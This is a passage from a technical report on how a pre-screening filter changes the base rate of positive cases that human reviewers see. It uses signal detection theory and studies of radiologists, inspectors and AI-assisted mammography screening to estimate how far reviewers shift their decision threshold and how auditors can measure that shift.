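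Lyu and colleagues propose that reviewers who get feedback watch their errors, while those who don't watch how often they flag a case. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. If the share of positive cases falls from 50% to 10%, false alarms rise from 50% to 90% of the reviewer's errors. A reviewer with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes stricter. A reviewer without feedback sees only that the share of cases they flag has fallen from 50% to 23%. They may think they have become too strict and start flagging more doubtful cases.

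The same reasoning would mislead reviewers after a filter that makes positives more common. In the running example, reviewers with a criterion of 0.80 flag 4% of all cases before the filter and 12% of the queue afterwards. If they concluded from this that they had become too lenient, they would raise their criterion when they should lower it. To flag only 4% again, they would need a criterion of about 1.68, and would catch 223 of the 900 positives instead of 521. Reviewers are not likely to raise their criterion that much, but Wolfe notes that in some studies people without feedback have become stricter at higher prevalence.

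In other experiments without feedback, the criterion moved little in either direction. In Wolfe's melanoma study, the average criterion was 0.34 when half the pictures showed melanoma and 0.31 when a fifth did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fingerprint examiners in another study showed neither effect without feedback. Three studies of people comparing photographs of faces had conflicting results on whether the criterion became more lenient.

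In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether professionals respond differently. They recruited 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists, to identify blast cells, the abnormal blood cells used in Trueblood's earlier experiments. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, blast cells made up half of the first 120 images and a fifth of the remaining 240. Nobody told participants the rate.

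With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells became rarer, though the professionals adjusted their threshold less than the novices did. Neither group adjusted significantly without feedback.

| Group, without feedback | Criterion at 50% blast cells | Criterion at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who had not yet had feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices who had already had feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 |
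| Professionals who had not yet had feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals who had already had feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The people who had feedback first faced a change like the one a filter causes when it makes positives more common. They went straight from a set in which 20% of the images showed blast cells, with feedback, to one in which 50% did, without feedback. Their criterion should have become more lenient, but it stayed strict. Neither the novices nor the professionals were more lenient in the last 60 of the 120 images than in the first 60. Reviewers who learned their criterion before a filter was introduced could likewise stay too strict afterward.

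The professionals were somewhat strict even before any feedback. This may reflect experience with rare blast cells at work, although the researchers did not know the rate there. They point out that in many large hospitals an automated image analyser does the initial screening, so technologists see a higher share of abnormal cells than the original samples contain. The pathologists who receive cases from the technologists see a still higher share. But staff may know the original rate and use it out of habit.

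Feedback matters less when somebody announces the rate. Trueblood and colleagues' participants and Zheng and colleagues' participants both shifted without feedback on their answers.

### Clear targets and doubtful ones

Reviewers can also count positives for themselves if they are sure of their answers. In visual search, a person looking for a letter T among Ls knows when they have found one, but a person deciding whether a bluish-purple dot is blue can't be sure they are right. This may explain why the low-prevalence effect is so common in visual search.

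*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared people's performance when 40% to 60% of displays contained a target and when 1% to 30% did, with most of the low rates between 2% and 5%. People were much stricter when targets were rare. Their criterion differed by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), while d′ showed no reliable change.

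The shift in decision threshold was an estimated 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). The shift also grew with the gap between the two base rates. Summaries after a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for them came from one publication.

These standard deviations describe how much participants differed from one another, so they are not units of c. A shift of 1.80 standard deviations can therefore be a large or small share of the optimal shift, and an operator cannot use it to predict where reviewers will set their threshold.

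The average shift is probably also too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and disappointing ones go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. But they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons, so their sample could easily be biased. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Their estimate for future studies ranges from −3.50 to −0.10, so even at the weak end people would become slightly stricter.

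Feedback can change how people respond to rare targets, even when the target is a plain letter. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments in which people looked for a T among Ls. The target appeared in 80% of the displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare and spent less time searching before answering "absent". The 98 people who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare.

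Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that the rarity of targets affects both how much evidence people require and when they stop searching. A reviewer who stops before reaching a tumour will miss it however lenient their criterion is. When reviewers search large images, an operator therefore cannot attribute every extra miss to the criterion, even if the hit and false-alarm rates suggest it.

### Summaries and warnings

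Factories have long had a version of this problem, because the share of faulty items changes from batch to batch. In *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, Embrey (1976) trained three students to detect "defects", which were faint spots of light. Each student had at least 2,000 practice trials, half of them with a defect. Embrey then compared sessions with defects in 50% of trials to sessions with defects in 10%. Before the 10% sessions, he told the students the rate would be low, but not how low.

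In some sessions, the students also saw printed counts of their hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections after every 100 answers, so they could work out the true base rate. With these counts, the average logarithm of β rose from 0.15 at the high rate to 1.35 at the low one. Without them, it rose only from 0.41 to 0.87, a rise that was not statistically significant. If Embrey used natural logarithms, the students made about 55% of the best shift with the counts and 21% without.

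Summaries can therefore help even though they arrive after many decisions, at least when people already know that the rate has changed. This is more encouraging than Caruso and colleagues' finding on summaries, but three students are too few to confirm it.

In another experiment, Embrey lowered the rate from 50% to 20% partway through a session. In the first session, he gave the students no warning and told them the rate would be the same as during practice. They did not significantly change their criterion, even though they received a summary after every 100 answers. In later sessions he warned them that a change was coming, and they became stricter with or without summaries. Their added experience with the task may explain part of the difference. An operator who leaves an old base rate in the training manual puts reviewers in much the same position as the students who weren't warned.

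Norton and colleagues' participants tracked changes in the rate without being warned of each one, but they knew the rate might change and learned the correct answer after every case. Reviewers who receive only a weekly report may need someone to tell them that the numbers reflect a change in the queue and not just chance.

The students who received a warning but no summaries kept getting stricter until the end of the session. Embrey thinks this happened because a strict inspector finds fewer defects, takes that as evidence that defects are rare, and becomes stricter still.

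Suppose 20% of cases are positive, both errors are equally bad, and an inspector with a d′ of 2 starts at the best criterion, 0.69. The inspector flags 16% of cases. An inspector who mistakes that 16% for the base rate will move the criterion to 0.83 and then flag 14%. If this repeats, the criterion settles at about 1.0, with 12% of cases flagged. With a d′ of 1 it does not settle, and the inspector soon flags almost nothing. Real people adjust less than this, which limits the drop in flagging. But they still learn a base rate poorly when the cases are hard and they get no feedback.

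Embrey also describes a study by Sims in which people inspected pictures of circuit boards. Before seeing each board, they predicted whether it would be faulty. Faults occurred in 26%, 14% or 2% of the boards. Within 30 boards, people's predictions differed between these rates, whether or not Sims had told them the rate. By the end, their estimates matched the share of boards they had rejected more closely than the share that were faulty. Embrey suspects that they learned quickly because the faults were much easier to see than the faint spots in his own study.

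Sims then told two people that 2% of the boards were faulty and, midway through the session, raised the rate to 14% without telling them. This resembles an unannounced filter that makes positives about seven times as common. One person's estimate caught up within 60 boards, and the other's did not change significantly. Sims did not measure their criterion, so even the first person may not have acted on the new estimate.

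### When reviewers hear back only about positive calls

In many queues, reviewers get feedback on only one kind of answer. At an airport, a screener who flags a bag may see a colleague open it, but nobody opens the bags the screener passes. A moderator may hear about wrongly removed posts through appeals but seldom about harmful posts that stayed up. Lyu and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper on the dots experiment that the effects of intermittent feedback were unknown, and they suggested testing incomplete and delayed feedback.

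In the running example, reviewers with a criterion of 0.80 find that 14% of the cases they flag are truly positive before the filter is introduced, and 75% are afterward with the same criterion. The odds that a flagged case is positive rise 18-fold, which is exactly the filter's likelihood ratio. A statistician who knew that the criterion had stayed the same could therefore work out the best shift in criterion from the flagged cases alone.

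Reviewers are unlikely to read the figures that way. When three out of four of their flags are suddenly right, they have good reason to feel successful, and they don't see the 379 positives they miss. At the best criterion, −0.65, only 32% of their flags would be right. To reach it, they would have to accept many more visible mistakes to catch positives that nobody had told them they were missing.

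When a filter makes positives rarer, the same feedback pushes reviewers in the right direction. The moderators in the earlier example start at a criterion of 0. Before the filter, 57% of the posts they flag break the rules, but afterwards only 25% do. The sudden rise in the share of wrong removals gives them a reason to require stronger evidence before flagging a post. If they move all the way to the best criterion, 0.69, the share of flagged posts that break the rules rises to 46%.

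An experiment by Han and Dobbins, which Wolfe describes, gives this reasoning some support. People who were told that their misses were correct became stricter, and people who were told that their false alarms were correct became more lenient. Getting no feedback on a miss is different from being told it was correct, but in both cases people never learn that it was a mistake.

Late feedback may also be out of date. If a radiologist learns a year later that a patient had cancer, the result reflects the queue as it was a year ago, and the operator may have changed the filter's cut-off since. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier research in which delayed feedback disrupted habit learning but not the learning of explicit rules. If the low-prevalence effect comes from habit, as they suggest, late results may help reviewers little until someone uses them to calculate the base rate and tells reviewers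 what it is.

Reviewers' likely response therefore depends on both the feedback they get and whether the filter raises or lowers the share of positive cases. The entries for feedback on positive calls are inferences from the arithmetic above, since none of these experiments tested a queue with that kind of feedback.

| What reviewers find out | Filter makes positives more common | Filter makes positives rarer |
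|---|---|---|
| The truth about every case, at once | They become more lenient, but not enough | They become stricter, but not enough |
| The new base rate, but no feedback | They become more lenient, but not enough | They become stricter, but not enough |
| Neither the rate nor the truth | They hardly move, or become stricter | They hardly move, or become more lenient if the category is vague |
| Only whether their positive calls were right | They probably stay too strict, because more of their flags are right | They probably become stricter, because more of their flags are wrong |

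If an operator plans neither feedback nor an announcement, it is safer to assume that reviewers will not shift their threshold at all than to count on half the best shift, unless positives are easy to recognise. Without a shift, reviewers in the running example would catch fewer positives than they did before the filter.

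## Checking the estimate against professional readers and working queues

The planning figure of half the best shift comes mostly from studies of students and online volunteers. Radiologists also move their criterion in the right direction when cancer becomes more common. The two most useful studies suggest that they make between a quarter and half of the best shift, and a quarter is probably closer to the effect of the base rate itself.

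### A reading list with cancer in half the cases

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening programme. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy. Nobody told the radiologists the proportion. Two of them assessed each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. At least six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with an AI system's scores and marks.

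The hospital's records included its radiologists' original decisions about these women, made when their mammograms were read in routine screening. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the counts.

| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |
| Hit rate | 61% | 81% | 75% |
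| False-alarm rate | 1.6% | 33% | 14% |
| d′ | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| c | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

Anyone repeating the calculation should use the counts in the paper's results table. The number of healthy women the original screeners correctly passed is 323 in the abstract but 373 in the table, and 373 matches the 98% given in both places.

Without AI, the radiologists' criterion was 1.15 lower than in the original screening. The best shift depends on the base rate in ordinary screening. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that a later trial in Stockholm found cancer in 269 of 55,581 women, or 0.5%. Going from 0.5% to the study's 50% multiplies the odds of cancer by 199. The radiologists' shift was therefore 53% of the best shift if we use the original d′ of 2.43 (−2.17), or 29% if we use the study's d′ of 1.33 (−3.99).

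Using the logarithm of β avoids choosing between the two, because the best shift on that scale doesn't depend on d′. The logarithm fell by 2.55, which is 48% of the best shift of 5.29. The starting rate of 0.5% leaves out cancers that screening missed. Including them would raise that rate to about 0.8% and the radiologists' share of the best shift to 53%.

That is very close to the planning figure, and more than the experiments on unannounced changes would predict. The professionals who looked for blast cells, for example, hardly changed their threshold without feedback. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more lenient without being aware of it. This is plausible because many of the cancers were obvious. The radiologists who did the first reading rated 75 of the 758 mammograms "definitely malignant", whereas an ordinary batch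 of that size would contain about six cancers of any kind.

The readers may also have expected a high rate of cancers from the start. Two of the three co-authored the study, and radiologists who take part in such experiments can guess that they will see more cancers than usual. Their criterion should be stricter in the first hundred mammograms than in the last hundred if they noticed the high rate gradually, but should differ little if they expected it all along.

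### Other differences between the two readings

The original screeners knew about any earlier biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported. The study radiologists did not have this information, and they could not compare the mammogram with earlier ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a later study that also left out earlier mammograms, notes that having them probably reduces false alarms.

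The missing information could account for much of the change in c. Suppose it made healthy women look more suspicious but did not change how women with cancer looked. A radiologist who kept the same cut-off would still recall 61% of the women with cancer, but would recall 15% of the healthy women instead of 1.6%. The measured c would fall from 0.93 to 0.38, which is nearly half of the observed shift. The rest, about 0.59, would be a real change in the cut-off, equal to 27% of the best shift at the original d′.

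A recall in the study also had no consequences. In a working programme, each false alarm means more tests and worry for a healthy woman, and consensus discussions are held partly to prevent this. The original discussions cleared 11 of the 17 healthy women whom a radiologist had flagged, while those in the study cleared only 2 of 126. Before the study's discussions, the logarithm of β had moved only 34% of the way to the best value. The discussions raised this to 48%, but they may have let more recalls stand simply because nobody would actually be called back.

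The study radiologists were also different people from the original screeners, and three readers are too few for personal differences to average out.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues raised the base rate by choosing women at random from each group. A filter would have selected by appearance, removing the mammograms it classified as harmless. Random selection makes the study a cleaner test of how radiologists respond to the base rate, because it leaves both curves unchanged. But the change was far larger than most filters cause. It was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 199, whereas Mirai's in the earlier mammography example was about 3. A radiologist is much less likely to notice a rise from 1 cancer in 131 mammograms to 1 in 45.

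### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test session

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) dealt with some of these problems in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

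Wolfe adds that false alarms were somewhat more common in the session. If d′ was the same in both settings, the change in misses implies that the criterion was 0.65 lower in the session. Wolfe puts the usual rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. If that rate rose to 50%, a radiologist with a d′ of 2 would do best to lower the criterion by about 2.83, so the estimated shift was 23% of the optimal one. If false alarms rose less than they would with a constant d′, the criterion shifted by less than 0.65.

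The two studies agree surprisingly well once we account for the missing information, with a real change in the cut-off of 0.59 in one and 0.65 in the other. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study also knew the session was a test, so part of their shift may reflect the lack of consequences. If reviewers can see for themselves that positives have become much more common, an operator could reasonably plan for a quarter of the best shift and treat half as optimistic. For a smaller, unannounced change, it is still safer to assume no shift.

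The stricter criterion in the clinic isn't necessarily a mistake, although Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of screening errors and calls "curing" the problem a valuable goal. Suppose radiologists in the clinic recall 8.1% of healthy women, as Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists did, and catch 70% of cancers. Lowering the criterion by 0.65 would raise these figures to about 23% and 88%. For every 1,000 women, that means roughly 146 extra false alarms and fewer than one extra cancer found, or about 230 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

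### Why accuracy can stay the same when the criterion moves

Other researchers have concluded that prevalence makes no difference to radiologists. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for small nodules in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. The researchers showed everyone the same images but changed how many abnormal ones the radiologists expected.

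Health Imaging's *Radiology* describes how each radiologist read the set on two days. One group expected 9 abnormal images on one day and 15 on the other. A second group expected 15 and 22. A third expected 15 on one day and received no number on the other. The researchers found no significant difference in the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of diagnostic accuracy.

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen negative one. This area is designed not to depend on the reader's criterion. If a reader becomes more suspicious of every image by the same amount, the order of the images stays the same, and so does the area.

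In the running example, the area is 0.92 at any criterion, so an auditor who looked only at the area would miss the reviewers' move from 0.80 to −0.65. Reed and colleagues' finding therefore shows that expectations did not noticeably affect how well radiologists distinguished abnormal images from normal ones, but the radiologists' criterion could have shifted by any amount.

The shift would probably have been small anyway. Expecting 15 abnormal images out of 30 instead of 9 changes the odds by a factor of only 2.3, which calls for a threshold shift of 0.42 at a d′ of 2. A radiologist who made a quarter of that shift would move the threshold by about 0.1, which would be hard to detect with 30 images.

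Some studies have measured misses directly and still found no effect of prevalence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that people, including novices, missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. That fits signal detection theory, in which a high d′ means that few cases lie close enough to the cut-off for a shift to change the verdict.

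The share of correct answers can also mislead, as it did for the phishing reviewer. On the 758 mammograms, the original screeners were right 80% of the time and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists 74%, but the second group caught 75 more cancers. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the second group did much better on this set.

### Airport screeners

Baggage screeners also search for rare targets in cluttered X-rays. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that compared low threat rates, such as 2% of bags, with higher ones, such as 50%. When threats were rare, people had lower hit and false-alarm rates, which indicates a stricter criterion. Wolfe reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in laboratory staff who check cervical cells for cancer.

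But eye-tracking experiments in the review show that people also look at fewer objects in each bag when threats are rare, and decide sooner that a bag is safe. So part of the rise in misses comes from shorter searches rather than a stricter criterion, as in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments.

### Software verdicts that pull reviewers back

In the second round of readings in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the AI system made radiologists better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but also stricter about calling a case cancer. Their criterion rose from −0.22 to 0.20, although half the women still had cancer. This was probably because an earlier study had set the system's threshold to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. On these mammograms, the system alone had a criterion of 0.63.

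The radiologists who did the first reading changed 66 verdicts from positive to negative after seeing the AI's assessment, and only 2 from negative to positive. The radiologist who did the second reading changed 102 to negative and 4 to positive. Among the women whose verdict became negative, 25 of the 66 from the first reading and 32 of the 102 from the second had cancer. Nearly all of these changes involved mammograms that the radiologists had considered only mildly suspicious.

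Showing reviewers a second verdict from software can therefore cancel part of the threshold shift that the filter requires, if the software's threshold is still set for the unfiltered stream. Software can also shift reviewers' thresholds in the opposite direction. *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* fitted signal detection models to the decisions of 20 radiologists on 1,163 cases and found that AI made them better at telling cases apart but also more lenient, with more false alarms.

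### A trial designed to use the base rate

The Swedish trial MASAI tried to change radiologists' criteria. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The two groups were on separate lists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted to use the resulting bias. They expected radiologists who knew how common cancer was in each group to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk women.

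Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. These figures give a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of 0.66 with AI, and a d′ of about 2.8 and a c of 0.77 without it.

A uniformly more lenient criterion would have raised false alarms along with hits, so it can't explain this result. Radiologists could have produced it by being stricter with low-risk women and more lenient with high-risk ones, because the extra false alarms in one group would offset the ones avoided in the other. But the AI also marked suspicious spots on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, which may have drawn attention to tumours that radiologists would have overlooked, and the trial can't separate this effect from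 a change in criterion.

Interim figures from the first 39,996 women in the AI group show how differently the radiologists treated the risk groups. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from Lång and colleagues' counts.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled among women with no cancer found | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
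| 8–9 | 6,351 | 4.7 | 2.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 72 | 7.8% | 50% |

Radiologists recalled healthy women about nine times as often in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. Some of this difference would have occurred without a change in the radiologists' criterion, because their evidence overlaps with the software's, as it did in Bernstein and colleagues' data. The rest looks like the intended change in the criterion.

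The figures suggest that radiologists recalled low-risk women too readily, at least by one standard. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a recall is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is above 4.8%. The average chance among recalled women in this group was 2.3%, so at least some of them were below that threshold. Symptoms complicate this comparison, because the programme recalls women who report a lump when the mammogram cannot safely rule out cancer. Symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

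At the other extreme, the researchers told radiologists to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. In the interim data, the radiologists recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They overruled the software in about six cases out of ten, despite the instruction and a cancer rate of at least 28%. That was too strict if more than 14 of the other 301 women had cancer, because with the same weighting of errors, recalling all of them would then have been better than recalling none.

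Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues suggest in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI during the trial as they found out what had happened to the women they recalled. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than ordinary screening in the interim analysis and 29% more by the end. Subtracting the interim counts from the final counts leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the ordinary screening group among women who joined later. This gap is larger than the interim one, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

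Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is running the same software on the mammograms of women in the group without AI. The team can then compare radiologists who knew the risk score with radiologists who did not, on mammograms with similar scores. The most informative comparison will be among women with scores of 1 to 7. The AI put no marks on these mammograms, so the main remaining difference is that one radiologist read them in the AI group, instead of two. Comparing that radiologist with the first reader in the other group would remove much of this difference.

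A large German programme gives an early hint that knowing a case is low-risk may not make radiologists much stricter. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports how radiologists with and without AI support handled mammograms that the software classed as normal. Those with AI recalled 1,905 of 154,891 women, or 1.2%, and found 20 cancers. Those without it recalled 1,162 of 107,164, or 1.1%, and found 25. If the "normal" tag had made radiologists stricter, the recall rate with AI should have been lower. But the study found that the way radiologists worked had left the AI group with a larger share of normal mammograms, so the two sets of women may not be comparable.

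### Cases that only the software flagged

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI added cases to a queue instead of removing them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that a radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results by who had flagged the mammogram.

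| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by one colleague, yet found twice as many cancers per mammogram discussed in the AI-only group. They seem to have required much stronger evidence to act on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague. If so, they gave too little weight to the software's selection, the mistake an operator would expect from reviewers of a filtered queue.

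The percentages don't prove this, because they describe the average recalled woman, while the criterion depends on the least suspicious woman radiologists would still recall. Suppose radiologists recalled every woman whose chance of cancer was above 2%. If the women flagged by one radiologist mostly had chances of about 3%, and those flagged by the AI had chances of either 22% or almost nothing, the same criterion would produce very different averages. The researchers point out that cancers flagged only by the AI may show signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, and two radiologists had already looked at these mammograms without flagging them.

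Cancers that appear in later years could help to settle the question. If many of the women whom the AI flagged and the radiologists cleared turn out to have had cancer, the radiologists' criterion for recall was too strict. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the people who settled disagreements overruled the AI's recommendation to recall some women who later proved to have cancer. The AI had marked the right place in about half of these women. To judge the criterion, one would also need to know how many healthy women the people settling disagreements correctly cleared.

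### Using the figures in other queues

The quarter-to-half range comes from radiologists with years of training, who usually work in pairs and discuss doubtful cases. An operator in another field can rely more on the direction of the shift than on its size.

For the phishing analysts in the earlier example, the base rate rises from 8% to 47%, which multiplies the odds by 10. With a d′ of 2, the best shift in criterion is −1.15. If a missed phishing message is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the analysts start at the best criterion, they would miss about 8 of every 80 phishing messages with no shift, 5 with a quarter of the best shift, 3 with half and fewer than 1 with all of it. Analysts who can open a suspicious link in a safe environment may be able to settle most doubtful cases. Their d′ would then be much higher, and an unchanged criterion would do less damage.

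In a lawsuit, lawyers may review documents that software has selected as probably relevant. This selection could easily raise the share of relevant documents from 1% to 50%, a change almost as large as in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, and reviewers would surely notice it. But relevance, like the severity of an insult, is partly open to interpretation, so reviewers who mark more documents as relevant may have broadened what they count as relevant instead of lowering their threshold. Before applying the radiologists' figures to document review or content moderation, an operator should have reviewers agree on how to judge a set of borderline cases, so that a later change in their verdicts can be traced to a change in how much evidence they require.

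## Measuring the threshold after the filter is switched on

Experiments and reader studies give an operator a range to plan with, but only measurement can show how far a particular team's threshold has moved. An auditor needs the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates on comparable cases from before and after the filter was switched on. The figures usually available from the queue's software cannot replace these rates.

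### Why dashboard figures mislead

A dashboard can easily show what share of cases reviewers flag, what share of those flags are correct (precision) and how often two reviewers agree. All three depend on the base rate. The table uses the running example, in which misses count 20 times as much as false alarms and reviewers have a d′ of 2. It includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

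| | Before the filter, c = 0.80 | After, c still 0.80 | After, c at its best value, −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | 4% | 12% | 45% |
| Precision of flags | 14% | 75% | 32% |
| Two reviewers agree | 93% | 87% | 59% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Hit rate | 58% | 58% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 4% | 36% |

The reviewers do not change between the first two columns, but they flag three times as large a share of cases, their precision rises fivefold, and the two measures of agreement move in opposite directions. Only the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

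The third column is more worrying for a manager who sets targets. Reviewers who make exactly the right adjustment lose precision and agree with each other much less often. A target for either figure would push them back towards the old threshold. (The agreement figures assume that two reviewers' impressions are independent among cases of the same true class. Real reviewers often stumble over the same cases and so agree more.)

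### A baseline on the right cases

The baseline has to come from before the change, and the best way to get it is to run the filter silently for a while. Reviewers still judge every case, and the software records which ones it would have kept. The reviewers' verdicts on those cases are the baseline.

A baseline from the whole stream can be badly misleading because the choice of cases alone can change c, as it did in the mammography example. Suppose the radiologists' c in a live queue were −0.10. They would seem to have made 70% of the shift that the simple formula prescribes if the baseline were 0.22, their c for the whole stream. But their c was already −0.04 for the mammograms that Mirai would have kept, so they would have made only about a third of the shift they needed.

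The silent run also makes missed positives easier to find. In the running example, about 1 in 230 of the cases that reviewers pass in the full stream is a missed positive, compared with about 1 in 14 of the passed cases that the filter would have kept.

An operator who has already switched the filter on can still compare the reviewers' criterion, c, with the best criterion for the queue. To work out the best criterion, the operator has to decide how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. The comparison also cannot show how far reviewers have shifted their criterion since the filter was switched on.

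### From labels to a share of the best shift

The auditor next draws a random sample of cases, including ones that reviewers passed, and has someone determine the true label of each without seeing the reviewer's verdict. The auditor then uses these labels to calculate each reviewer's hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c in each period.

Suppose the auditor labels 650 randomly chosen cases from each period for one reviewer, and that each sample contains 100 positives and 550 negatives.

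| | Baseline | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 100 positives | 58 | 72 |
| False alarms, of 550 negatives | 20 | 44 |
| d′ | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The reviewer's criterion has moved by −0.39. If the filter's evidence is independent of the reviewer's, the best shift is −1.45, so the reviewer has made 27% of it. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, runs from about 12% to 42%. This is enough to conclude that the reviewer has shifted the criterion, but probably by less than half the best amount.

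### When only flagged cases get labels

Many organisations learn the truth only about cases that reviewers flag, because only those go on to a biopsy, an investigation or an appeal. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of the effect in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

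Counting only the biopsied patients gives a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. The correction applies the share of cancers among biopsied patients with each scan result to all patients with that result. This gives 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected hit rate is about 57% and the corrected false-alarm rate is 9%.

Uneven checking biases the criterion, c, almost entirely without affecting sensitivity, d′. By these figures, the correction moves c from −0.56 (clearly lenient) to 0.59 (clearly strict), while d′ only moves from 1.55 to 1.54. Doctors biopsied abnormal scans 7.5 times as often as normal ones, which inflated hits relative to misses and false alarms relative to correct rejections by the same factor. An operator who starts checking the cases that reviewers passed more thoroughly when the filter goes live would therefore see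 uncorrected values of c rise, even if no reviewer had changed.

Statisticians Begg and Greenes devised this correction, and *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* sets it out cell by cell. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared two newer methods with it in simulations and got similar results, so an auditor loses little by using the simple arithmetic. All these methods assume that, among cases with the same verdict, the choice of which to label doesn't depend on whether a case is actually positive. Appeals break that assumption because people are more likely to contest a wrongful removal.

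The correction is also fragile when there are few labelled misses. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 87% and c would be 0.14. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%.

Sampling by verdict can estimate c well with fewer labels, provided the sample includes enough passed cases. If a reviewer in the running example judged the whole queue at the old criterion, a sample of 100 flagged and 300 passed cases would include about 22 missed positives. After the correction, the standard error of c would be about 0.07, slightly below the 0.08 from 650 cases drawn regardless of verdict.

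### Rates of 0 or 1

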